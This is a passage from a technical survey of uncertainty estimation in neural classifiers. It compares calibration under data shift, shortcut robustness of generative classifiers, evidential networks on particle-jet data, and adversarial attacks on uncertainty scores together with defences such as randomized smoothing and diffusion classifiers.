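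The combined rule should give the density ratio a large weight only if answering an OOD input is usually a mistake. It is a mistake when the image shows some other body part, but the abstention test included no such images, so the scanner networks' disadvantage on them has not been measured. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing by detection when the aim is to notice that the incoming data have changed and the model may need retraining, and by accuracy after abstention when the aim is to pass doubtful cases to a clinician.

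## Calibration when the data shift

All the rules for abstaining compare a score with a threshold, and people usually set that threshold on familiar data. When the data shift, the threshold still works only if the classifier becomes less confident as it makes more mistakes. Most do become less confident, but often not by enough.

### What calibration can mean under shift

Shifted data can still have correct labels, as a blurred photograph of a dog does. Confidence should then fall as accuracy falls, so that users can see that the classifier has become less reliable. In the earlier example, a drifting sensor adds 1 to every reading. Accuracy falls from 97.7% to 92.0%, but average confidence falls only from 97.7% to 95.7%. More readings now land near the boundary, where confidence is low, but others land well inside the wrong class, where the classifier is confident.

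No method that uses one reading at a time can fully correct this. A reading of 1 comes from the right-hand class with probability 0.98 if the sensor works and 0.5 if it has drifted. A classifier could state a lower confidence at 1, but it would then be underconfident whenever the sensor works. Whether confidence falls by the right amount therefore depends on both the method and where the shift moves the inputs.

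If an input belongs to a new class, every answer is wrong. Perfect calibration would require a confidence of zero, but the class probabilities add up to 1, so with K classes the largest is at least 1/K. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) choose nearly equal class probabilities as their target instead, as Carlotti and colleagues did for house numbers. A system with a separate measure of unfamiliarity, such as vacuity, could leave the class probabilities alone and refuse the input.

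Since calibration error ignores how well a classifier tells the classes apart, Ovadia and colleagues also report the Brier score, which splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability + uncertainty − resolution

Reliability measures miscalibration and is zero for a perfectly calibrated classifier. Uncertainty depends only on how common each class is. Resolution measures how far the predictions for individual inputs usefully depart from the overall class frequencies. On the line, uncertainty is 0.5. The classifier that always answers 0.5 has zero resolution, while the correct formula has a resolution of 0.466. This accounts for the whole difference between their Brier scores.

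### Corruptions of increasing strength

Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on clean images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on 80 shifted versions of each test set, made by applying 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. The table shows the median and upper quartile of the expected calibration error over these versions, and the median Brier score for ImageNet.

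| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | ImageNet, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Variational inference, last layer | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.766 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |

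Calibration generally got worse as the corruption grew stronger, but much less for ensembles. Temperature scaling worked well under mild corruption, with a lower-quartile calibration error of 0.022 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.031 for the ensemble. Under strong corruption it was less well calibrated than the ensemble, because it divides all logits by the same number, chosen on clean images, whatever the input. An ensemble's average prediction becomes less confident when its members disagree, so its confidence can adapt to the input.

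The ensemble's advantage did not come from its size alone, since a single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. Most of the benefit came from the first five members.

Dropout's results on ImageNet show why the Brier score matters. Dropout was much better calibrated than the plain network, meaning its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, but its Brier score was worse because its predictions were less informative.

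Ovadia and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods on digits is a poor guide to their ranking on other data. On digits, variational inference over all layers was the least accurate method on clean images but the best when the images were strongly rotated or shifted. It did not keep this lead on CIFAR-10, and they found it hard to get working on ImageNet at all.

They also trained networks to predict clicks on advertisements from 37 million examples, and simulated shift by replacing some of the categories in the input with random ones. Temperature scaling slightly worsened the median Brier score, from 0.385 for the plain network to 0.391. The ensemble had the best Brier score, 0.366, but its median calibration error of 0.100 was no better than the plain network's 0.097. However, the ensemble did better than the other methods on the reliability part of the Brier score, another measure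 of calibration, over most of the range of shift. That part largely explains how the methods ranked.

New classes remained a problem for every method. Ovadia and colleagues tested the methods on a mix of DNA from the ten known classes of bacteria and the 60 unseen classes that Ren and colleagues had used. The ensemble did best, but even when its confidence was 0.9 or more, it was right less than 65% of the time.

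### Feature density as a guide to errors

Methods based on feature density need only one pass through one network, so they would be an alternative to ensembles that takes less computation. Postels, Segu and colleagues tested several of them under shift in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021). Most of these methods produce an uncertainty score instead of a probability, so the researchers could not compare stated confidence with accuracy. Instead, they measured how well each score ranked wrong answers above right ones. They call this calibration too, although it is a weaker requirement than matching confidence to accuracy.

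The table shows AUROCs for this ranking. For the last column, networks labelled every pixel in street scenes from a driving simulator. They were trained on midday scenes and tested on scenes with the sun lowered to just below the horizon and rain added.

| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.843 |
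| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| Posterior network | 0.784 | 0.743 | not tested |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

Deep deterministic uncertainty, which scores inputs by feature density alone, was the worst method in every column. On the driving scenes it ranked errors slightly worse than guessing. Postels and colleagues explain that features contain much information unrelated to whether the answer is right. For example, a street at dusk looks unusual, but most of its pixels may still be easy to label.

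The test was even somewhat easier for density scores because it pooled clean and corrupted images. Accuracy falls as corruption grows, so a score that only detected corruption would still rank many errors correctly.

SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process and computes uncertainty from the resulting class probabilities. Postels and colleagues describe it as the only single-pass method that consistently beat softmax. That holds for the corrupted photographs, but on the driving scenes SNGP only matched softmax. Dropout did slightly worse there, and only the ensemble did better, by 0.009.

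Strengthening the distance constraints that should prevent feature collapse did not reliably improve the ranking of errors. The clearest improvement came instead from making the network keep enough information to reconstruct its input.

### Natural shifts and text classifiers

Blur and noise are easy to add, but they may not resemble the changes that a classifier meets in use. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, tested Bayesian methods on WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural shifts. The classification tasks were:

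- animals in photographs from camera traps at new locations (182 species)
- buildings and land use in satellite images from different years (62 classes)
- genetic treatments of cells in images from new experimental batches (1,139 classes)
- toxic online comments, scored on the demographic group with the lowest accuracy
- star ratings in product reviews by new reviewers

Ordinary calibration error does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Seligmann and colleagues therefore also use a signed version:

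signed error = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) · (accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin)

A negative value means the classifier is mostly overconfident, and a positive value means it is mostly underconfident. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out, but most classifiers in these experiments were nearly always one or the other.

On the three image tasks, ensembles were more accurate and generally better calibrated than single networks, even though their members all started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the starting weights of their last layers. Ensembles of Bayesian networks were only slightly better than ordinary ensembles. The signed error showed that averaging mainly lowers confidence. That helps when the single networks are overconfident, but where they were already fairly well calibrated, the ensembles tended to become underconfident.

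For the two text tasks, Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, as a classifier. Ensembles were no more accurate than single networks on these tasks and almost never better calibrated. The researchers suspect that all the ensemble members started close together and ended up at the same peak of the posterior. This can't be the whole explanation, because the members of the image ensembles also started from one pretrained network. The researchers note that the failure may be specific to DistilBERT.

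On text, too, high accuracy did not guarantee good calibration. Bayes by Backprop, applied to the last layer, was among the most accurate methods on both tasks, but it was no better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning, and on the product reviews it was significantly more overconfident. Its stated confidence was therefore a poor guide to when to abstain. SWAG, which samples weights from late training snapshots, had the lowest confidence on both tasks, which made it underconfident on the reviews.

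DistilBERT has about 67 million parameters, far fewer than current language models, so these results do not establish how ensembles and Bayesian methods behave in classifiers built on much larger models.

### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty separate

When the data shift, it would help to know which kind of uncertainty has risen. Collecting new data is the remedy for epistemic uncertainty, but new data of the same kind will not reduce aleatoric uncertainty. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested nineteen methods on this and other tasks, eighteen of them on ImageNet. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over class probabilities, which is used to calculate average entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

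The two estimates had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and of at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Adding epistemic uncertainty artificially did not lower the correlations much.

Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous images, so the networks also learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45, and they attribute the rest to the formulas that split the uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues object that the true quantities can also be strongly correlated, for instance if a classifier errs mostly on ambiguous inputs, and that the estimates should then be strongly correlated too.

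The limit of 0.45 comes from comparing human disagreement with the networks' own estimates of epistemic uncertainty. If those estimates are noisy, the true correlation could be higher, so the limit does not settle the question. But a user who sees both estimates rise under shift cannot tell from them which remedy to choose.

Mucsányi and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the ordinary network's uncertainty and the Mahalanobis score, which measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class, allowing for the spread of the features. They see such pairs as a promising start, but low correlation alone is weak evidence, since a random number would also be uncorrelated with the network's uncertainty.

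The Mahalanobis score was also the best at telling corrupted images from clean ones, but it was the only method trained for that task, and its training used corruptions of the same strength as the test. It had no advantage at the next corruption strength. Deep deterministic uncertainty, which also relies on feature density but had no such training, came last with an AUROC of 0.675.

Evidential and posterior networks were the best at detecting their own mistakes on clean images. Most other methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of the plain network's. But the two evidential methods were less accurate, so they had no advantage in accuracy after abstention.

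The 2026 comparison by Paplhám and colleagues, described in the previous section, extends this work to regret. It uses *probly*, a software library whose developers published their own benchmark in the same year and also found that the best method depended on the task. These newer comparisons cover detection, abstention and choosing which examples to label, but they do not test whether confidence falls with accuracy as data shift, so they do not replace the results of Ovadia and colleagues and Seligmann and colleagues on that question.

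### Generative classifiers and shortcuts

A classifier can also cope with shift by making fewer mistakes. Many mistakes under shift come from shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In one collection of celebrity portraits, few of the men are blond, so a network that should recognize blond hair may learn to recognize women instead and then fail on blond men.

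Li and colleagues tested whether generative classifiers avoid this in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, whose results on familiar data appeared in an earlier section. In Camelyon, the tissue-slide dataset, the training images come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth. The satellite test images come from different years than the training images, and the score is accuracy in the region where the classifier does worst. For the other three datasets, the score is accuracy on the group the classifier gets wrong most often, such as birds on an unusual background.

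The table gives accuracies under shift. The middle column shows the best result among standard training and three methods designed to counter shortcuts.

| Data | Standard training | Best discriminative method | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| Hair colour | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
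| Online comments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier was the most accurate on all five, although its lead on hair colour was small. Li and colleagues chose all settings by accuracy on familiar data, so they did not tune any method to the shift. On hair colour and online comments, the generative classifier was less accurate than standard training on familiar data but more accurate under shift. It therefore did better under shift than expected from its accuracy on familiar data, which researchers call effective robustness. On birds and satellite images, its improvement under shift was about what would be expected from its higher accuracy on familiar data.

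Their explanation is that once a discriminative classifier can label most examples confidently with a shortcut, the loss on those examples is close to zero and it learns almost nothing more from them. It then memorizes the exceptions. A generative classifier has to model the whole input, so it must also learn the other features. Li and colleagues checked this on the comments by measuring how strongly examples still changed the weights during training. The effect of examples that fit the shortcut soon vanished in the discriminative network, but stayed high and even grew slightly in the generative one.

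The label accounts for only a tiny part of a generative model's loss, which can make such models poor classifiers, as an earlier section explained. The label's small share of the loss also helps when the data shift, because learning a shortcut to the label barely reduces the loss.

They also tested other explanations by training language models of the same architecture and size in different ways. A model trained to predict the label was right on 35.7% of the comments in the worst group. Training it to predict the text as well gave 35.4%, so modelling the text was not enough by itself. Training it to predict the text given the label gave 61.4%. On images, larger discriminative networks did not close the gap.

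Pretraining may explain part of the diffusion models' lead on birds. These models worked on compressed images, and the compressor had been trained on other data, whereas the discriminative networks started from scratch. When Li and colleagues used a simple compressor fitted only to each dataset, accuracy on the worst group of birds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still far above the discriminative result of 32.9%. Accuracy on tissue slides from the new hospital rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. They also fine-tuned a pretrained discriminative network on hair colour, which helped but did not significantly close the gap.

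A small example with Gaussian features shows when the advantage disappears. The label y is −1 or +1, and the input consists of

- a core feature, normally distributed around y with standard deviation σ
- a shortcut, equal to yB with probability 0.9 and −yB otherwise
- many features of pure noise

Li and colleagues compared logistic regression, which is discriminative, with Gaussian discriminant analysis with a shared covariance matrix. The Gaussian method weights each independent feature by the difference between its class means divided by its variance. With exact estimates, a typical core feature moves the logit by 2/σ², and the shortcut moves it by 1.6/0.36 ≈ 4.4, whatever the value of B.

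With σ = 0.15, the core feature contributes about 89 and easily outweighs a misleading shortcut. With σ = 0.6, it contributes only 5.6 on average, and the classifier misclassifies about 37% of the examples with a misleading shortcut. In the experiments, the Gaussian method gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 examples when σ was 0.15, whereas logistic regression needed thousands. At σ = 0.6, the Gaussian method did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. Generative training favours features that predict the label consistently, which helps only if the core feature is more consistent than the shortcut.

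Training each diffusion model was manageable, taking about three days on one graphics card, but classifying images with it takes far more computation than with an ordinary classifier. An ordinary classifier runs its network once per image. The diffusion model runs its network 200 times per image with two classes, and about 8,200 times with the 62 classes of satellite images, even though it drops unpromising classes early. Li and colleagues themselves call the current amount of computation impractical.

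All these results measure accuracy, so they do not show whether the generative classifier is less confident when it is wrong, and it still misclassified 64% of the satellite images in the worst region. There is also no particular reason to expect a diffusion classifier's probabilities to be calibrated, as an earlier section explained.

### Particle jets

The 2018 evidential loss has also been tested on particle physics data, which are very different from photographs. When protons collide at high energy, they can produce jets, narrow sprays of particles, and physicists want to know which kind of particle started each one. *Evidential deep learning for uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection in jet identification* (Khot, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the loss to three collections of simulated jets and compared it with an ensemble of ten networks and with ten passes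 of dropout.

The table gives accuracy, then the AUROC for detecting the classifier's own errors. The evidential network used a tenth of the original penalty on misleading evidence.

| Number of classes | Evidential | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.7%, 0.902 | 93.7%, 0.890 | 93.3%, 0.887 |
| 5 | 79.9%, 0.811 | 80.6%, 0.772 | 79.7%, 0.743 |
| 10 | 79.2%, 0.842 | 80.5%, 0.782 | 79.3%, 0.745 |

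The evidential network was the best at detecting its errors and needed only a tenth of the computation for prediction. However, the comparison favours it because Khot and colleagues scored the ensemble and dropout by the spread of the predicted probabilities, which measures disagreement. They did not test the top probability of the average prediction, the usual baseline for detecting errors.

They then withheld some kinds of jet from training in the five-class collection and tried to detect them. These are the AUROCs:

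| Withheld jets | Evidential, no penalty | Evidential, a tenth | Evidential, full penalty | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks | 0.380 | 0.701 | 0.743 | 0.766 |
| W and Z bosons | 0.824 | 0.701 | 0.666 | 0.741 |
| All three | 0.386 | 0.713 | 0.690 | 0.741 |

The best penalty depended on which jets were missing from training, which nobody would know in advance. Without a penalty, the evidential network detected W and Z bosons best but usually assigned top quarks less uncertainty than the jets it had trained on. The ensemble was more consistent, but the paper reports the same accuracy and AUROC for it in the last two tests. The other methods' accuracies clearly differ between those tests, so one pair of the ensemble's figures may be a copying error.

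Khot and colleagues found that vacuity did not separate unknown jets from known jets whose classes are hard to tell apart. Quark and gluon jets look much alike, and the evidential network often assigned them little evidence even when it classified them correctly. This is consistent with what Davies and colleagues suspect, that the penalty removes evidence wherever classes overlap. Vacuity also stayed constant as the training set grew, which Shen and colleagues' formula implies for closely related losses.

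The training and test jets came from the same kind of simulation, so the study does not show how the uncertainty would respond to real collisions. Differences between the simulation and the detector would introduce another shift.

### Limits of the shift tests

The comparisons by Ovadia, Postels and Mucsányi and their colleagues share much of their test material, because all three used corruptions from a collection that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between tests on unrelated shifts. Averages over the collection also give each corruption equal weight, but a ship's camera may often be exposed to fog and hardly ever to the others.

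Researchers can also tune a method to the test. The Mahalanobis score, for example, lost its lead at the next strength of corruption. Choosing the best of several scores after seeing the results is a milder form of this. Mucsányi and colleagues tried fourteen ways of turning each predicted distribution into a single number and reported the one that worked best. This shows what a method can achieve, but a user without examples of the coming shift might choose a worse score.

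Missing baselines also limit both comparisons. Ovadia and colleagues applied temperature scaling only to a single network, so their results do not show how a scaled ensemble would compare. Li and colleagues' main comparison leaves out pretrained discriminative classifiers, which most people would use in practice.

A benchmark result sometimes reflects an implementation detail instead of the shift. Seligmann and colleagues left Camelyon out of their main comparison because they traced much of the accuracy loss at the new hospital to batch normalization. Li and colleagues' discriminative networks on the same slides were ResNets, which normally include batch normalization, so part of the generative classifier's lead may come from avoiding it. The test set also covers only one new hospital, so even a large number of slides cannot show how much the results would vary between hospitals.

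## Inputs altered to deceive the classifier

An attacker searches for the change to an input that does the most damage, whereas fog, a drifting sensor or a new hospital changes inputs in ways that don't depend on the classifier. Tests usually limit the attacker to small changes, for example at most 8/255 of the range of each colour value, which are hard to see. Random changes of that size rarely fool a classifier, but a deliberate search often finds one that does. Good average performance on corrupted inputs is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will withstand attacks.

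### Aiming at the uncertainty

An attacker who has the network's weights can compute how each pixel affects any of its outputs, including the uncertainty score. Suppose a left-hand input lies at 0.4 on the line. The classifier favours the right-hand class, which is incorrect, with a probability of 0.83, but it abstains because its threshold is 0.9. If an attacker moves the input to 0.6, the probability rises to 0.92 and the classifier gives the wrong answer. A test that counts changed labels would miss this attack, because the predicted label stays the same. Moving a right-hand input from 0.6 to 0.4 makes the classifier abstain on an input it had classified correctly.

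*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* describes an attack that raises the confidence of wrong answers above that of right ones. It leaves every predicted label unchanged, so accuracy does not drop. If a mislabelled image of a dog ranks just above a correctly labelled image in confidence, the classifier must either answer both and accept an error, or refuse both and lose coverage. Very small changes to the images are enough, because no image has to cross a class boundary.

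Ledda (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, points to attacks that cause a wrong prediction and also keep the uncertainty low enough to escape detection. Such attacks can evade a defence that some researchers have proposed, which uses uncertainty to detect altered inputs because those inputs should look uncertain.

### A one-step attack on the label

Sensoy and colleagues tested their 2020 network, which was trained on generated outliers, with a single-step attack that changes every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss. As ε grew and the network began to misclassify digits, the entropy of its predictions rose towards the maximum. It rose higher than for any other method compared, and the pattern was the same on five CIFAR-10 classes.

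The classifier is right to become uncertain as it starts to fail, because it can then abstain, but the attack was not designed to prevent this. To raise the loss, the attack only has to reduce support for the true class, which can happen when an image ends up between classes or far from all of them. The step is also crude, moving a digit of 28 by 28 pixels a total distance of 0.1 · √784 = 2.8 when ε = 0.1, and the network has learned from its generated outliers to give distorted digits little evidence.

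The test examines one altered image for each original and each ε, but robustness concerns every image within the limit. Some image within that limit may get a wrong label and low entropy, and only an attack that searches for such images and fails can provide evidence that none exist.

### Attacks on Dirichlet networks

In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) ran such attacks on four kinds of network that predict a Dirichlet distribution: posterior networks, prior networks, distilled ensembles and the 2018 evidential network. Their attacks took many small steps instead of a single step. They used differential entropy, which measures the overall spread of the distribution, as the uncertainty score.

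Their first attacks aimed only to change the predicted label. The score indicated well which answers were right on unaltered images, but much less well under attack. It also failed to separate altered images from originals, which they measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. With equal numbers of each, guessing scores 50% and a completely reversed ranking scores 30.7%. On CIFAR-10, the networks scored between 48% and 63% for the smallest changes and between 31% and 43% for the largest. The strongly altered images therefore tended to look more certain than the originals, the opposite of what Sensoy and colleagues saw. A likely reason is that many small steps can move an image far into the region of the wrong class.

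They then attacked the uncertainty score itself, making either CIFAR-10 images look unfamiliar or house numbers look familiar. The table shows how well the score separated the two sets of images. With the standard test set sizes, guessing would give about 28 and a completely reversed ranking would give 15.4.

| Network | No attack | CIFAR-10 altered, size 0.1 | CIFAR-10 altered, size 0.5 | House numbers altered, size 0.1 | House numbers altered, size 0.5 |
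|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 81.8 | 64.3 | 22.4 | 60.5 | 23.3 |
| Prior | 54.4 | 40.1 | 17.9 | 40.7 | 19.5 |
| Distilled ensemble | 82.8 | 71.4 | 28.9 | 72.0 | 20.8 |
| Evidential | 80.3 | 62.4 | 21.7 | 58.2 | 34.6 |

At size 0.5, most of the networks did worse than guessing. At size 2, either attack completely reversed the distilled ensemble's ranking.

The posterior network seemed to do better on Sensorless Drive, the collection of motor currents. When the attack altered readings from the withheld classes, the network's score fell from 74.5 to 32.1 at size 0.5, but then rose to 99.4 at size 4. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that the network's density model may explain the good results for large changes, but an attacker allowed a change of size 4 can also make one of size 0.5, so a competent attack cannot become less effective as the limit grows. The rise therefore shows that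 the search failed at large sizes, perhaps because the density is so flat far from the data that it gives no direction to follow. When the attack altered familiar readings instead, the score never rose above 46.

### What smoothing recovers

One remedy is adversarial training, which adds deceptively altered inputs to the training set. Another is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the majority label. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so if the majority is clear, no alteration within a calculable distance can change the result, except for a small chance that the sampled copies were unrepresentative.

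The 2020 version of the study applied this to deciding whether an image was familiar or unfamiliar. The table shows the percentage of images for which the decision was both correct and guaranteed, with noise of standard deviation 0.1.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | CIFAR-10, trained with noise | House numbers, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 23.6 | 99.3 | 63.3 | 93.4 |
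| Prior | 83.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 97.5 |
| Distilled ensemble | 63.7 | 27.9 | 68.6 | 86.3 |
| Evidential | 53.2 | 54.9 | 58.9 | 92.9 |

Training with noise helped three of the four networks but left the prior network rejecting almost every input. The guaranteed distances averaged between 0.06 and 0.28, well below the 0.5 at which the attacks had done most of their damage. A guarantee can also apply to a wrong verdict, as when the normally trained posterior network gave 74.9% of the CIFAR-10 images a guaranteed verdict of "unfamiliar".

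In the version published in 2021, Kopetzki and colleagues report that adversarial training had only a minor effect, while median smoothing made the networks significantly more robust. Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, had used median smoothing to obtain guarantees for programs that locate objects in images. It suits outputs that are numbers instead of classes, such as an uncertainty score. The program computes the score for many noisy copies and reports the median. If the noise has standard deviation σ and an attacker moves the input by at most r, the new median lies between two percentiles of the original scores:

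Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With r at half of σ, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. The guarantee is useful if the scores in that range all lie on the same side of the threshold for abstaining.

The usual randomized smoothing guarantee covers only the predicted class. A system that abstains also needs a guarantee on its uncertainty score, because an attacker can leave the class unchanged and move the score across the rejection threshold. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines the smoothing guarantee with rejection by uncertainty score.

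### Comparing evidence across transformed copies

Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025), in *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*, also use several copies of each input, but look at how much the copies disagree. Their method works with a finished evidential network:

1. Transform the input in several ways that should not change its label.
2. Compute a Dirichlet distribution for each copy.
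3. Measure two kinds of conflict. One is how much each class's Dirichlet number varies between copies, relative to its average. The other is how strongly a single copy supports competing classes.
4. Combine the two into a conflict score C.
5. Average the Dirichlet numbers over the copies and multiply them by exp(−δC), where δ sets the strength of the correction.

If two copies give (9, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 9), their average is (5, 2, 5), with a vacuity of 0.25, the same as for each copy alone. With δ = 1 and the simplest settings for the other constants, C is about 0.54, which shrinks the Dirichlet numbers by 42% and raises the vacuity to 0.43. The class probabilities stay the same because every number shrinks by the same factor.

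The second kind of conflict can arise even when all the copies agree. If every copy gives (100, 100, 100), C is still about 0.74 with the same settings, so the method also removes evidence from inputs that are merely ambiguous. This blurs the distinction between overlap and ignorance that the Dirichlet distribution was meant to capture.

The table shows the percentage of attacked inputs that a digit classifier still answered, so lower is better. Each column uses a different set of unfamiliar test images.

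| Method | Clothes | Japanese characters | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior network | 61.1 | 23.9 | 15.8 |
| Evidential | 52.2 | 20.9 | 7.8 |
| Evidential, smoothed | 48.8 | 15.0 | 6.6 |
| Density-aware | 28.7 | 10.1 | 12.3 |
| Averaged over transformed copies | 16.4 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| The same, with conflict correction | 15.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

The smoothed version, based on the proposal by Kopetzki and colleagues, recovered little here. The full conflict-aware method did much better, cutting the share from 20.0% to 1.3% on CIFAR-10 with house numbers. It answered slightly fewer ordinary digits, for instance 94.2% instead of 96.6% in the test with clothes. Most of the improvement comes from averaging over the transformed copies. The conflict correction lowered the share by about one point or less, while the share varied by about six points between runs in the test with clothes. The correction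 mattered more when the copies came from dropout instead of transformations, lowering the share from 38.8% to 21.6%.

How much this proves depends on whether the attacker knew of the defence. An attack designed against the plain evidential network may rely on a precise pattern of pixels, which a transformation can spoil. An attacker who knows about the copies can instead search for a change that works on all of them and produces little conflict. The core results of Barker and colleagues describe the attack as a many-step search with a limited total distance, but don't establish whether the attacker knew about the copies. Their theorem proves that C stays between 0 and 1 and does not fall when either kind of conflict grows, but it doesn't prove that an attack must cause conflict.

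### Generative classifiers on digits

The case for generative classifiers is that an attacker has to make the input look like another class, and a small change should not be able to do that. Schott and colleagues built their model with one autoencoder per digit for this purpose, and its structure allows a proof. Leave aside the penalty for unusual codes, and let d be the distance from an image to its best copy as the true digit, and d′ the distance to the best copy as any other digit. If an attacker moves the image by r, the first distance grows by at most r and the second shrinks by at most r. The label therefore cannot change while

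r < (d′ − d) / 2

With d = 5 and d′ = 8, the image is safe from any change shorter than 1.5. Schott and colleagues estimated an average guaranteed distance of 0.69 on MNIST. This figure is an estimate because the search may not find the best code. Their strongest attacks needed a median distance of 2.3.

The model classified 80% of the digits correctly when an attacker could move an image by a distance of up to 1.5, but only 8% when every pixel could change by up to 0.3. The per-pixel limit is far looser because it allows a total distance of up to 0.3 · √784 = 8.4. A version that first rounds each pixel to black or white reached 77% under the per-pixel limit but only 39% under the distance limit. The robustness therefore depends on the type of change.

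Fetaya and colleagues trained class-conditional flows that were robust on MNIST, but the robustness broke down completely on the photographs in CIFAR-10. They also proved that even a nearly optimal generative classifier is not guaranteed to detect altered inputs. A model can fit the data almost perfectly on average and still be wrong in regions too rare to affect that average, and an attacker can search for those regions.

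### Diffusion classifiers

In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) report much better results on CIFAR-10. Their classifier first changes the image to raise its density under a diffusion model, then picks the class label that best helps the model predict noise added to the image. To save time, they modified the network to predict the noise for all classes in one run.

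The classifier was 75.67% accurate when each colour value could change by up to 8/255, compared with 70.90% for the best network with adversarial training and 72.66% for the best defence that relies on randomness or adapts to each input. Its lead was more than 30 percentage points against types of change that adversarial training had not covered. The attacker in these tests knew the defence and could compute gradients through it.

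Chen and colleagues also show why readers should treat such figures with caution. DiffPure, an earlier defence, adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Its accuracy under attack had been 71.29%, but they lowered it to 44.53% by using exact gradients and a better step size. They found that the diffusion model left enough of the alteration in place to fool the classifier, rather than turning the image into another class.

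They measured the 75.67% on their own defence, so a better attack might lower it too. They did check whether randomness in the defence was hiding the direction in which an attack should search, which is one common reason attacks fail, and found that the classifier's gradients varied very little from one computation to the next.

Their theory offers less support than it appears to. They derive the ideal diffusion classifier, which roughly assigns an image to the class whose known examples lie closest, and conclude that it would resist all the usual attacks. But their ideal model is fitted to both the training and the test images, so a slightly altered test image is closest to its own original, which has the right label. A real model isn't trained on the test images, so it can't rely on this match.

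Diffusion models provide proven bounds when they serve as the denoiser in randomized smoothing. This method adds noise to the image, removes it with the diffusion model and gives the result to an ordinary classifier, so the bounds do not depend on a generative classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out that errors in estimating the noise move the denoised images away from the classifier's training data, which can lower the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee.

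All these results for diffusion classifiers concern the label. If a system also refuses inputs of low density, an attacker can target the density too, and density can be easy to change. Kim and Yoon lowered the density of house numbers by adding noise with a standard deviation of only about a third of 8/255, and such noise would presumably lower the density of familiar photographs too. Chen and colleagues' classifier first moves each image towards higher density, which makes the label more robust, but this step would also raise the density of an unfamiliar image. A system that uses density to decide when to abstain would therefore have to measure it before that step, on the image that the attacker controls.
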